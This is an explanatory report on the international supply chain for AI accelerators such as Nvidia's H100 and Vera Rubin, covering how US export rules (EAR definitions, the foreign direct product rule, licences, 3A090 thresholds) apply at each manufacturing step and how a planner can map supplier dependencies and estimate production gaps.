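# AI chips made, tested and repaired abroad, and how export rules disrupt the work

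## How an AI chip is made and what an export licence is

The H100 is an AI accelerator, a chip that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models. The American company Nvidia designed it, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make its main parts. Tom's Hardware reported in *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022) that the US government told Nvidia in August 2022, while the chip was still in development, to obtain a licence before exporting it to China, and that Nvidia warned investors it might not finish the H100 on time.

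The government was targeting sales to Chinese customers, but Nvidia also could no longer send its manufacturing partners in China samples to work on without a licence. Export controls are rules that require government permission before certain goods, software or know-how may go abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR can delay a chip that nobody has yet sold, partly because of where the chip travels during manufacturing and partly because of what the regulations count as an export.

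### From design to customer

Work on an accelerator starts on computers. Nvidia's engineers describe the circuits in code, then use electronic design automation software, chiefly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, to turn the description into a layout of transistors and wires. Some of these engineers work outside California. According to its accounts for the year to January 2022 (NVIDIA, 2022), Nvidia's German subsidiary did research and development, along with sales promotion, for a US company in the group and for Mellanox Technologies, an Israeli one. The design stage ends with tape-out, when Nvidia sends the finished layout as a data file to a foundry, a company that fabricates chips to other firms' designs. Export law applies at this point because technical data has crossed a border, even though no goods have.

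Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the foundry for the H100. It uses the chip's layout to make a set of photomasks, plates that carry the pattern of each layer. It then builds the chip up on silicon wafers by depositing material, printing the pattern with light and etching away the excess, over hundreds of steps and several months. The H100's processor die, the bare piece of silicon, measures 814 square millimetres, close to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Only about sixty dies fit on a wafer, and some of those fail. The plant uses machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Many of the wafers and chemicals also come from Japan. The finished wafers usually stay in Taiwan.

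An accelerator also needs memory close to the processor, because the chip spends much of its time fetching numbers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) meets this need by stacking several memory dies and joining them with vertical connections through the silicon. The South Korean company SK Hynix was the first volume supplier of HBM for the H100. Samsung, also South Korean, and the American firm Micron make HBM too. SK Hynix's finished stacks go by air from South Korea to Taiwan.

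There TSMC joins memory and processor in a step called advanced packaging. In TSMC's main form of it, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), the processor die and the memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon with very fine wiring. The interposer sits on a substrate, a small multilayer board from suppliers such as Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan. Some chip companies give part of this work to outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs), which package and test finished dies. ASE, the largest OSAT, is Taiwanese. Amkor is American but does much of its packaging in South Korea and elsewhere in Asia.

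Testing companies such as Taiwan's King Yuan Electronics then run the packaged chips at high temperature and operating speed, discard those that fail and sort the rest by performance.

The first working chips of a new design are engineering samples, which are meant for laboratories and partners and are not for sale. Some are flown to Nvidia's own laboratories, where engineers test them for faults. Others go to the companies that will build boards and servers, which need real chips to finalise a server's power supply, cooling and low-level software. Fixing a serious fault requires new photomasks and another pass through the foundry. The 2022 licence requirement threatened this cycle of shipping, testing and correcting. Tom's Hardware judged that Nvidia's inability to send samples to its Chinese manufacturing partners could delay the H100-based products.

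Once the design is sound, contract manufacturers build the chips into boards. In the main data-centre version of the H100, each chip sits on a module, a board with its own power circuitry, and eight modules plug into a larger baseboard, which also holds switch chips that link them. Taiwanese firms such as Foxconn and Wistron do this assembly at plants in Taiwan, China and other countries. The baseboards then go to server makers such as Quanta of Taiwan and Supermicro and Dell of the United States, which have factories in Taiwan, Mexico, Malaysia, the United States and elsewhere. A board can easily cross two borders between the module plant and the customer's building.

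In the German accounts, Nvidia records that ownership of its products passes directly from Nvidia Singapore to the customer, though the goods need not go through Singapore. In 2022 Nvidia handled orders and logistics for the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, through a facility in Hong Kong.

A customer with a faulty board asks for a return merchandise authorization (RMA) and ships the board to a repair centre, which may be in a third country. The centre repairs the board or sends a replacement. Tom's Hardware interpreted part of the permission that Nvidia obtained in September 2022 as covering shipments of A100 chips and parts to China, for example for repair, to support customers in the United States.

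### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the EAR, defines an export as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner. A reexport is a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in the item's end use or end user within one foreign country. If an item passes through intermediate countries, BIS treats the shipment as one to the final destination.

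These definitions do not mention price, contract or sale. They mention ownership only for spacecraft, where passing title to a foreigner can itself be an export. For a chip, they depend on whether it moved or whether its user or use changed. A free sample is therefore an export when it leaves the United States, and so is a loan that the borrower will return in a month. A board sent to a foreign repair shop is an export even though the American customer still owns it, and so is a prototype that Nvidia sends from California to its own laboratory abroad. The definitions are this broad because BIS is concerned with who could use the hardware, and a working sample computes as well as a chip that somebody paid for. A firm can argue that a sample in its own locked laboratory carries much less risk than a container of servers bound for a stranger. Where BIS accepts that argument, it accommodates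 it through the permissions it grants, without changing the definition of an export.

BIS export rules cover technology as well as goods. Technology broadly means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. It can be released through a conversation, a document or a look at equipment that reveals the information. If an engineer in Santa Clara releases controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same room, BIS treats this as an export to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Information already published without restriction falls outside the rules. Nvidia reported in an August 2022 filing, which Shacknews reproduced in *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022), that exporting technology to support or develop the covered products, including the H100, also required a licence.

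Under Part 734, sending or storing unclassified technology with strong end-to-end encryption is not an export, as long as the sender does not intentionally store it in a Country Group D:5 country (the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China). This covers a layout file in transit, but when the foreign recipient decrypts and reads it, a release takes place that needs the same permission as any other.

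The in-country transfer is the term a firm is most likely to overlook, because nothing has to move. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026, gives an example. (Following an executive order, it uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where older rules use "artificial intelligence".) Suppose a data centre outside the United States lawfully receives accelerators and later begins to supply a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The owner or operator must then obtain a licence, even though the servers have not moved.

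### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

All three definitions apply only to items "subject to the EAR". These include everything physically in the United States, even goods in transit, so a pallet that stops in Alaska on its way from Taipei to Mexico is subject to the EAR for that reason alone. They also include everything of US origin, wherever it is, and some foreign goods with enough controlled US content. A die designed by engineers in California may fit none of these descriptions if TSMC made it in Taiwan and it goes straight from there to a customer in a third country.

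The foreign direct product rule closes that gap by bringing foreign-made goods under the EAR when their makers used certain US technology or tools. It is a family of rules, each for a different class of goods, and section 734.9(h) covers advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. For an H100 die, it works in three steps.

1. The item must be of a listed kind. The H100 is, under the control-list entry for advanced AI chips.
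2. The item must have a listed link to US technology, and either of two links is enough. The item may be the direct product of specified technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR. Or a foreign plant may have made it, where the plant, or a "major component" of it, is the direct product of specified US technology or software. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production and expressly includes testing equipment.
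3. The item must be going to a place that the rule covers. For advanced AI chips that is any location worldwide.

The second step gives the rule most of its reach. If a plant uses an etching machine from a Californian company, and that machine is essential to production and derived from the listed technology, the rule can cover the listed chips the plant makes. A machine made outside the United States can also count if it derives from the specified US technology. No leading-edge plant is known to run without such machines. Even if a foundry removed them all, its chips could still be covered because of the software used to design them.

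The worldwide reach in the third step is unusual. The corresponding rule for chipmaking equipment covers only goods bound for Macau or a D:5 country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote much else in November 2026 but kept the worldwide scope for AI chips, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau's *foreign direct product rules analysis table* lists the input, plant, product and destination for each rule, but it predates the November changes.

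The control-list entry for AI chips also has a paragraph for HBM, so shipping a stack from SK Hynix's plant in South Korea to Taiwan can be a reexport under US law, even if the stack has never been in the United States. The terms apply to the H100's route as follows.

| Movement | Term under the EAR |
|---|---|
| Nvidia sends the layout from California to TSMC in Taiwan | Export of technology |
| SK Hynix ships HBM from South Korea to Taiwan | Reexport |
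| TSMC hands packaged chips to a test house in Taiwan | In-country transfer, if the end user or end use changes |
| A sample flies from Taiwan to Nvidia's laboratory in California | None of the three, since the goods are entering the United States |
| Nvidia sends that sample on to a board maker in China | Export |
| Baseboards go from Taiwan to a server plant in Mexico | Reexport |
| A customer in Texas sends a faulty board to a repair centre in Hong Kong | Export |
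| The repair centre sends the board back to Texas | None of the three |

A shipment that is none of the three is cleared only under these US definitions. Under Part 734, complying with the EAR does not excuse anyone from foreign law, so a shipment out of Taiwan may also need Taiwanese permission.

Foreign suppliers often cannot tell by looking at their goods whether one of these rules covers them. BIS therefore offers a model certificate in which a supplier states that an item would be subject to the EAR if it later went to a covered destination or user. The certificate is voluntary, and BIS does not consider it a sufficient check by the buyer on its own. BIS can also notify a single company that particular foreign-made goods are subject to the EAR and need a licence. It may do so orally, with written notice to follow within two working days.

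### Licences and the ways around them

Most items subject to the EAR move without a licence. To find out whether a shipment needs one, the firm has to check the item's classification, destination, user and use. Only some combinations of these trigger a requirement.

When an export requires a licence, the firm applies to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), naming the goods, the parties and the intended use. The licence permits only what BIS approves, under the conditions it sets. A licence for sales to one customer does not let the firm send spare parts to another.

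How hard a licence is to get depends on the review policy that BIS attaches to the requirement. Under a "presumption of denial", officials start from refusal, and the applicant has to give them a reason to approve the export. Under "case by case" review, they weigh each transaction without presuming either answer. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China and Macau of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips from the first policy to the second, on conditions that included commercial availability in the United States. These exports still need a licence, and BIS can still refuse one. Under either policy, a development team doesn't know when the decision will come, which can matter as much as the odds of approval to a firm with a tape-out date.

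A licence exception is a standing permission in the EAR to ship without applying for a licence if the shipment meets stated conditions. The exporter decides for itself whether the shipment meets them, and is liable for the violation if it is wrong. The most important exception for chip production is License Exception ACM (Advanced Compute Manufacturing), which covers shipments of controlled chips for the purpose of manufacturing them. The November 2026 rule kept ACM but removed two other exceptions that concerned AI chips, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

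BIS issues a general licence once, and any firm that meets its terms may use it without applying. A temporary general licence also has an end date, and BIS can use one to keep existing supply chains running while firms rearrange them. The Congressional Research Service, in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), describes the objection that Chinese firms can stockpile a controlled technology if sales may continue for a period after the controls take effect. This objection is strongest where a general licence permits sales to Chinese buyers, and much weaker where it covers only production steps in China for customers elsewhere, because the finished goods leave the country.

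The authorization Nvidia obtained on 1 September 2022 was narrower than any of these standing permissions. It applied to one company and covered the "exports, reexports, and in-country transfers" needed to continue developing the H100, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022). The authorization needed all three terms. Permission for exports alone would have let a sample leave California but would not have covered its onward trip from Taiwan to a partner in China.

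## Finding which steps depend on foreign suppliers

Before a company can ask for the kind of permission that Nvidia obtained in September 2022, it has to know the route its chips take and which stops it could lose and still ship. Its supplier list doesn't provide enough information, because it covers only the firms the company pays directly and often gives a head office address.

### Five entries for each step

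The planner starts with the bill of materials, the list of every part in the finished product. For each part, the planner identifies the plant that made it and the inputs that plant cannot do without, then traces those inputs the same way until the only ones left are ordinary goods with many sellers. The Congressional Research Service's grouping of inputs for advanced chips can serve as a checklist: design and intellectual property, materials, processed inputs such as photomasks, manufacturing processes, equipment, design software, and packaging and testing. A server maker has to add circuit boards, optical parts, rack assembly and repair.

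Each step then gets five entries:

- The supplier and its parent company. US licence requirements for Nvidia's faster chips also apply to recipients whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another D:5 country, so a Chinese-owned plant in Thailand needs a line of its own.
- The site where the work happens. Samsung Electro-Mechanics, a South Korean component maker, supplies Nvidia with substrates from Sejong and Busan but is also adding capacity in Vietnam.
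- The number of qualified alternatives, meaning other plants whose output has already passed the buyer's tests for this exact part. A plant that makes something similar counts as zero until it passes.
- The time to requalify. Requalification is the set of tests that a new plant, part or process must pass before its output may ship. The entry should include the wait for free capacity and the time to make a first batch.
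- The stock in hand, in weeks of use.

The suppliers' own suppliers are easy to miss. According to *Business*, the opening chapter of Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia may buy memory and substrates itself but leaves its suppliers to procure most raw materials. A supplier map based on Nvidia's purchase records would therefore include the substrate but omit the film and glass cloth inside it.

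Planners also tend to confuse stock with orders. Nvidia's supply and capacity commitments reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $119 billion two quarters earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia attributed the latest rise mainly to multiyear memory purchases and expects $203 billion of the total to fall in its next financial year. These commitments give Nvidia a place in the queue, but they don't keep an assembly line running if a supplier cannot ship.

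Firms seldom publish requalification times, so the planner usually has to ask engineers or infer them from how long comparable projects took. New processes take a long time to qualify. TSMC set up a development line in 2025 for CoPoS, a packaging method that replaces round wafers with panels. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) gives June 2026 as the earliest date for qualifying CoPoS materials and equipment, mid-2027 for pilot production, and 2028 to 2029 for full-scale production. A second plant running a process that already works should need much less time, though location also matters. NVIDIA warns investors that its expansion outside Asia depends on how quickly the manufacturers around a new site can raise output.

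### Why market share misleads

A rack can ship only when all its parts have arrived. If *s* is the weekly supply of a part and *n* is the number of that part in each rack, weekly output is the smallest value of *s*/*n* across all the parts. A shortage of a cheap part can therefore limit output as much as a shortage of an expensive one. Nvidia's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 accelerators (which Nvidia calls graphics processing units, or GPUs) and 36 central processors. A builder with enough processors for 100 racks but enough circuit boards for only 60 can ship 60, and the remaining processors, which are its most expensive parts, stay in a warehouse.

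In 2026, Intel told the US securities regulator that a shortage of packaging substrates had kept it from fully meeting demand for data-centre processors, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Substrate shortages emerge as AI chip market's new bottleneck*. Intel then signed two supply agreements that it expects to cost between $5.3 billion and $6.1 billion. Although Intel runs its own chip plants, it could not ship enough finished products because it lacked a part that other companies make.

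Market share can understate dependence on a supplier. In *Foundry 2.0*, an analysis from the research firm IDC, Zeng (2026) expects TSMC to hold 44% of the foundry market in 2026, but that figure covers every kind of chip. NVIDIA (2026) announced on 17 November that Vera Rubin uses TSMC's 5nm and 3nm processes and its CoWoS packaging, and named no other foundry. As far as outsiders can tell, TSMC's share for that product is 100%.

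Market share at one step can also hide a dependence one level further up the supply chain. At least six companies make the substrates under advanced processors, but all of them build their wiring layers with an insulating film from one Japanese company, Ajinomoto. Tom's Hardware's *The state of ABF substrates in data center silicon in 2026* (2026) puts Ajinomoto's share of that film at a reported 95% or more but gives no source for the figure. A buyer with contracts at three substrate makers is therefore protected against a fire at one substrate plant, but not against a halt in the film supply.

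A supplier's share still helps to estimate how much supply remains if that supplier is lost. If it provided a share *s* of a part, and the other qualified suppliers can raise their output by a fraction *e*, the buyer keeps (1 − *s*)(1 + *e*) of its supply. Losing a 60% supplier when the others can add 20% leaves 48%. In 2026 *e* was close to zero for many parts, and large buyers were reserving what new capacity there was. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reports that Nvidia signed agreements worth billions of dollars with six suppliers in October, in return for capacity due in 2027 and 2028. A smaller chip company's qualified alternative may have no spare capacity for it.

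### A 2026 rack, step by step

Nearly all the high-value work on Vera Rubin takes place in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. The wafers come from TSMC. According to Zeng, the company's target for 3nm wafers is 165,000 a month, but makers of phone and computer chips also use that capacity. TSMC projects that demand for AI accelerator wafers will grow 11-fold from 2022 to 2026 (TrendForce, *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*). Nvidia also buys wafers from Samsung, but to move a design there, engineers would have to lay the chip out again for Samsung's process and order new photomasks.

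Figures for advanced packaging are mostly analysts' estimates, and they go out of date quickly. In December 2024, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) reported a forecast that TSMC would reach 90,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026. That is at least a quarter below what institutional investors expected by June 2026, which according to TrendForce was 120,000 to 140,000 a month from TSMC that year. Zeng's figure for TSMC's target, 125,000, is within that range. The investors also expected another 50,000 to 60,000 from OSATs, and expected the shortfall to shrink from about 20% of demand to about 10% by the end of the year.

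The location of that capacity matters as much as its size. The TSMC packaging plants in the 2024 forecast are in Tainan, Zhunan and Chiayi, all in Taiwan. Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL), an OSAT that is expanding with Nvidia's money, is also adding its lines in Taiwan and is due to finish by mid-2029. Using SPIL protects Nvidia from a fault at TSMC but not from an event that closes Taiwan's ports. Amkor offers more protection against such an event because its agreements with Nvidia, worth nearly $3 billion, cover South Korea and Arizona.

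Nvidia buys high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from all three companies that make it. SK Hynix sold more than half of the world's HBM in 2025 by most analysts' counts. SK Hynix and Samsung make HBM mainly in South Korea, while Micron relies on plants in Taiwan and Japan. The other Korean company could perhaps take some of the orders if a fire stopped one Korean plant, but a dispute or new law that stopped exports from South Korea would leave only Micron.

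Substrates come from Ibiden in Japan, Unimicron and Kinsus in Taiwan, and Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea. The companies' own dates for new capacity are a fair guide to how long a buyer would wait if existing plants were full. Kinsus plans to start production under its new Nvidia agreement in the second half of 2027 and reach full additional capacity in the third quarter of 2028. Samsung Electro-Mechanics gives September 2028 for its new facilities in Sejong and June 2030 for those in Vietnam, and has told investors that the expansion will not meet all its customers' demand. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Nvidia expand agreement to increase substrate capacity, production capabilities* gives 2029 for full-scale production under the Nvidia agreement. A company that lost a substrate supplier at the end of 2026 might therefore wait close to two years for new capacity,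 unless it could outbid another buyer for existing capacity.

T-Glass, a glass cloth that barely expands when heated, stiffens the substrates. Large packages need it because warping breaks a substrate's connections. The Japanese firm Nittobo plans to spend another 20 billion yen (about $127 million) to raise its T-Glass capacity to 3.6 times the fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029, according to Li (2026), in *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*. That is about one three-thousandth of Nvidia's outstanding supply commitments. Nittobo and Taiwan Glass are the two largest makers of fibreglass cloth, and Taiwan Glass is also short of capacity, according to Wang (2026), in *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027*.

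Ordinary circuit boards have become scarce too. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI demand triggers massive PCB shortage for PC makers* (2026), which relays interviews by Nikkei Asia, one board maker said some orders would take as long as 30 months. A Taiwanese computer maker said the price of copper-clad laminate, the sheet material used to make the boards, had risen at least 12-fold since July. The managers interviewed were unnamed, and several work in the PC business. AI customers are outbidding PC makers, so makers of AI servers probably pay more but get their boards sooner.

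Testing is one of the most concentrated steps. Uko reports that King Yuan Electronics (KYEC) of Taiwan handles nearly all of Nvidia's chip testing. Nvidia says its suppliers will double testing capacity between 2026 and 2027. That will shorten the queue, but Nvidia will depend just as much on KYEC if KYEC adds most of the new capacity.

Assembly is harder to locate. NVIDIA lists Hon Hai (the parent company of the Foxconn group), Wistron and Fabrinet as contract manufacturers, but does not give their shares of the work or their locations. Foxconn alone has plants in Asia, North America and Europe, and the server makers are also widely spread. In *Segment Information*, a note in the same annual report, NVIDIA estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers with headquarters in Taiwan was for end customers in the United States and Europe. Many of those Taiwanese customers are server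 makers, so the figure indicates that they build much of what Western buyers use. It does not show where the factories are, because NVIDIA counts customers by headquarters.

### What still comes from China

China's contribution to Western AI hardware is now mostly outside the accelerator package. The largest item is probably the pluggable optical module, which turns electrical signals into light so that racks can exchange data over fibre. Innolight of Suzhou and Eoptolink of Chengdu are among the world's biggest makers, and American cloud companies are among their main customers. Both have opened plants in Thailand, but the parent companies are still Chinese.

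Nvidia is developing an alternative to some of these modules. It uses optical engines, made by SPIL, that do the same conversion inside the package of a network switch. NVIDIA (2026) says SPIL will raise its capacity for them 15-fold by mid-2027 and aims to double it again by the end of 2028. The announcement doesn't give SPIL's current capacity, so readers can't tell from it how many pluggable modules the engines would replace.

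Circuit boards are the other large item. Victory Giant Technology and WUS Printed Circuit, both Chinese, make the dense multilayer boards that AI servers need, and Shengyi Technology, also Chinese, is a major producer of laminate. Samsung and SK Hynix make some ordinary memory at their plants in China. BIS has withdrawn the standing authorization that let those plants receive US chipmaking equipment until the end of 2025. The plants do not make HBM, but servers also need conventional memory and storage drives. Power supplies, cables, connectors and heat sinks are smaller items, but Chinese factories are often the cheapest source, and few companies trace these parts to the plant that made them. The map should also include gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, which Beijing has put under its own export controls.

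Most of these parts are shipped out of China and fitted to the accelerator elsewhere, so the American buyer can get them without sending a restricted chip to China. It may still send drawings or test equipment. Nvidia had a harder problem in August 2022 because it had to send working H100 samples to Chinese partners. A planner should therefore record whether each Chinese site ever receives an accelerator or its technical data. If a site receives neither, its main risks come from Chinese rules and tariffs.

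### How long production would last

The five entries are enough to work out when a cut-off would stop shipments and for how long. Let *B* be the stock of a part in weeks of use, including parts already built into later products. Let *T* be the working time between that stock and a finished rack, and *N* the time until a new source delivers its first parts. After a cut-off, racks keep shipping for *B* + *T* weeks, and the new source's parts reach a finished rack after *N* + *T* weeks. The gap is *N* − *B* weeks, which doesn't depend on *T*. A longer production line after the lost step therefore gives more warning of a stoppage but doesn't shorten it.

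The table applies this to a rack like Vera Rubin NVL72. The companies are real examples of suppliers for each step, but public sources don't show which of them have passed Nvidia's tests for this rack. The week figures are all assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic, because Nvidia does not publish its stock of each part. Each row covers the racks that depended on the lost source and assumes that the other sources have no spare capacity.

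| Step and source lost | Other sources | Stock (*B*) | Time to finished rack (*T*) | Racks last (*B* + *T*) | New source delivers (*N*) | Gap (*N* − *B*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack assembly: Foxconn, several countries | Wistron, Quanta | 1 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 11 |
| Optical modules: Innolight, China | Eoptolink, Coherent | 4 | 0 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| Chip testing: KYEC, Taiwan | SPIL, on new lines | 2 | 4 | 6 | 26 | 24 |
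| Advanced packaging: TSMC, Taiwan | SPIL, Amkor | 2 | 6 | 8 | 52 | 50 |
| Circuit boards: Victory Giant, China | WUS and others | 5 | 4 | 9 | 26 | 21 |
| Substrates: Ibiden, Japan | Unimicron, Kinsus, Samsung Electro-Mechanics | 6 | 8 | 14 | 52 | 46 |
| HBM: SK Hynix, South Korea | Samsung, Micron | 4 | 12 | 16 | 52 | 48 |
| Processor wafers: TSMC, Taiwan | None named | 5 | 12 | 17 | 104 | 99 |
| Build-up film: Ajinomoto, Japan | Very small makers | 14 | 16 | 30 | 78 | 64 |
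| Glass cloth: Nittobo, Japan | Taiwan Glass | 12 | 20 | 32 | 52 | 40 |

The rows are ordered by how soon losing each step would stop production, soonest first. Optical modules rank near the top because a rack's owner could not connect it to other racks without them, although the rack would still work, since its 72 accelerators communicate over copper. The order near the top is fairly reliable whatever numbers a planner uses, because steps late in the process have little work in progress after them. The gaps in the last column are much less certain because they depend on *N*, and a single fact can change them. If TSMC already ran the same process at a qualified plant outside Taiwan with spare capacity, the two years for wafers might fall to a few months.

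A company can hold extra stock to shorten a supply gap, but the cost depends on the step. Ten more weeks of glass cloth would cost Nvidia little if Nittobo had any to sell. To cover ten more weeks of lost packaging or testing, Nvidia would have to hold ten weeks of finished accelerators. These would be worth about $83 billion at selling prices, based on its data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026. For packaging and testing, a second qualified site is usually cheaper than extra stock, even if it stands half idle.

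Governments set export rules by country, so the planner should also group the rows by place. When several steps fail together, rack production stops at the first shortage and resumes only when the slowest replacement has reached a finished rack. On the table's assumptions, losing the Taiwanese sources would stop production of the dependent racks after 6 weeks, and the first new ones would appear after 116 weeks. That is 110 weeks without output, longer than for any single row. The gap would be 80 weeks for the Japanese sources, 48 for the Korean one and 26 for the Chinese ones. The Chinese figure is the most likely to be too low, because it covers only optical modules and circuit boards and leaves out the cables, connectors and power parts that nobody has traced.

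## Deciding which shipments need a licence

The firm has to check each shipment to and from every supplier on the map separately. An accelerator needs a licence if it is on the control list, US law covers it, and its destination, recipient or use triggers a requirement, unless an exception applies. A shipment can therefore need a licence even if its destination alone wouldn't require one, as when a server is going to Germany but the buyer's parent company is in Shanghai.

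Several licence requirements changed on 19 November 2026, when the remote access rule (RIN 0694-AK50) took effect. It is an interim final rule, so it already binds firms while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027, and its details may change. Goods already on their way on 19 November could travel under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

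### Is the item covered?

Entry 3A090 on the control list classifies AI chips by total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the current formulas and thresholds. The previous test depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, and Nvidia stayed under the limit by selling Chinese customers the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links.

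TPP measures how much arithmetic a chip can do, weighted by the precision of the numbers:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, at which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a 2 because datasheets count that as two operations, so the datasheet figure is normally 2 × MacTOPS. Bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. The firm calculates the product for each precision the chip supports, adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip, and takes the highest total.

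Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The area, in square millimetres, includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the raised designs that foundries use in their more advanced processes. So a designer can't lower the density by adding a large, cheap die from an old process.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
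| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The thresholds include performance density because a buyer could wire together many small chips to replace a large one. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 on 250 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 8 and falls under 3A090.a. A chip with the same TPP on 800 square millimetres has a density of 2.5, and neither 3A090.a nor 3A090.b applies.

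For the fastest version of the H100, the calculation goes like this:

1. The chip performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 989 × 16 is about 15,800.
2. With 8-bit numbers it performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long, which gives the same product. With 32-bit numbers it manages only about 67 trillion, or a little over 2,100. The TPP is therefore about 15,800.
3. The die measures 814 square millimetres, so the performance density is 15,800 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

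Either number alone puts the H100 well inside 3A090.a. Nvidia's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique that skips zeros in the data. TPP is based on dense calculations, so using the datasheet figure doubles the calculated TPP.

The November 2026 rule for data centres sets a threshold of 12 million TPP. That equals roughly 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) credits to TechCrunch. The slower plug-in card version of the H100 has a TPP of about 12,100, so nearly 1,000 of those would fit under the same limit.

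A chip just below the thresholds may still need a licence. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of 2.9, which kept it out of both paragraphs, but in April 2025 the US government told the company that it needed a licence for the chip. The rules are looser for gaming chips, because the two paragraphs don't apply to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 that its maker doesn't design or market for data centres.

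Entry 4A090 covers computers and assemblies, such as servers and boards, that contain a chip meeting 3A090. Products classified under other entries, for instance because they include encryption, carry the suffix ".z" if they also meet the AI chip thresholds. HBM is in 3A090.c, which instead sets a limit of 2 on bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by the area of the stack in square millimetres. The controls also cover bare dies. BIS presumes that an advanced logic die coming from a foundry is a 3A090.a data-centre chip, and BIS (2026) describes three ways to overcome the presumption, which depend on the status of the designer or the packager.

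TPP is a theoretical peak, so a broken module normally keeps its classification. So does a sample that engineers are running at reduced speed.

### Does US law reach it?

Current accelerators are nearly always subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) because of the foreign direct product rule. Checking whether the EAR applies saves more work on ordinary parts. For example, a heat sink that a Taiwanese firm makes to its own design and ships to Mexico is probably outside the EAR.

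A chip can remain under US jurisdiction after a foreign factory builds it into a larger product. The EAR's de minimis rule releases foreign-made goods whose controlled US content is below a set share of their value, usually 25%. But a foreign-made 3A090 chip that is subject to the EAR stays subject to it inside a foreign-made board or server, according to a National Law Review (2026) summary of the November rule. Under the new data-centre control, Morrison Foerster notes, a reexporter who knows of a prohibited use can't rely on de minimis treatment for US-origin chips either.

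### Where is it going?

For most of the time since October 2023, firms have needed licences to send AI chips to countries in the EAR's groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (arms embargoes). Countries that also appear in A:5 or A:6, two groups of closer partners, are exempt. Taiwan and South Korea are not restricted destinations.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to replace this with a worldwide system. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* required a licence for 3A090.a chips everywhere, sorted countries into tiers that were treated differently, and controlled the weights (the trained numbers that make a model work) of the most advanced closed AI models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. For eighteen months afterwards, the published regulations required licences that BIS said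 it did not expect firms to obtain, and lawyers had to work out which older requirements in the unenforced text still applied.

The November 2026 rule formally rescinds that framework, including its worldwide licence requirement, its tiers and its control on model weights. It restores the licence requirement for the three D groups and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees an unacceptable risk that chips will be diverted to buyers who could not lawfully receive them. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS reviews applications for these five countries case by case. According to National Law Review, it considers US security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of the country's own export controls, and the country's cooperation with BIS on enforcement.

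The requirement applies to shipments "to or within" these countries. When a Malaysian server plant sells a finished server to a Malaysian data centre, the sale is an in-country transfer and can need a licence just as an import does. An invoice that passes through Singapore doesn't trigger the requirement.

The rules are less clear on whether the less powerful 3A090.b chips need a licence for the five countries. BIS put the new requirement in the part of section 742.6 that its earlier guidance associates with ".a" items, but Holland & Knight describe the requirement as covering 3A090 and 4A090 items generally. A firm shipping .b chips to Malaysia should first confirm with BIS whether it needs a licence.

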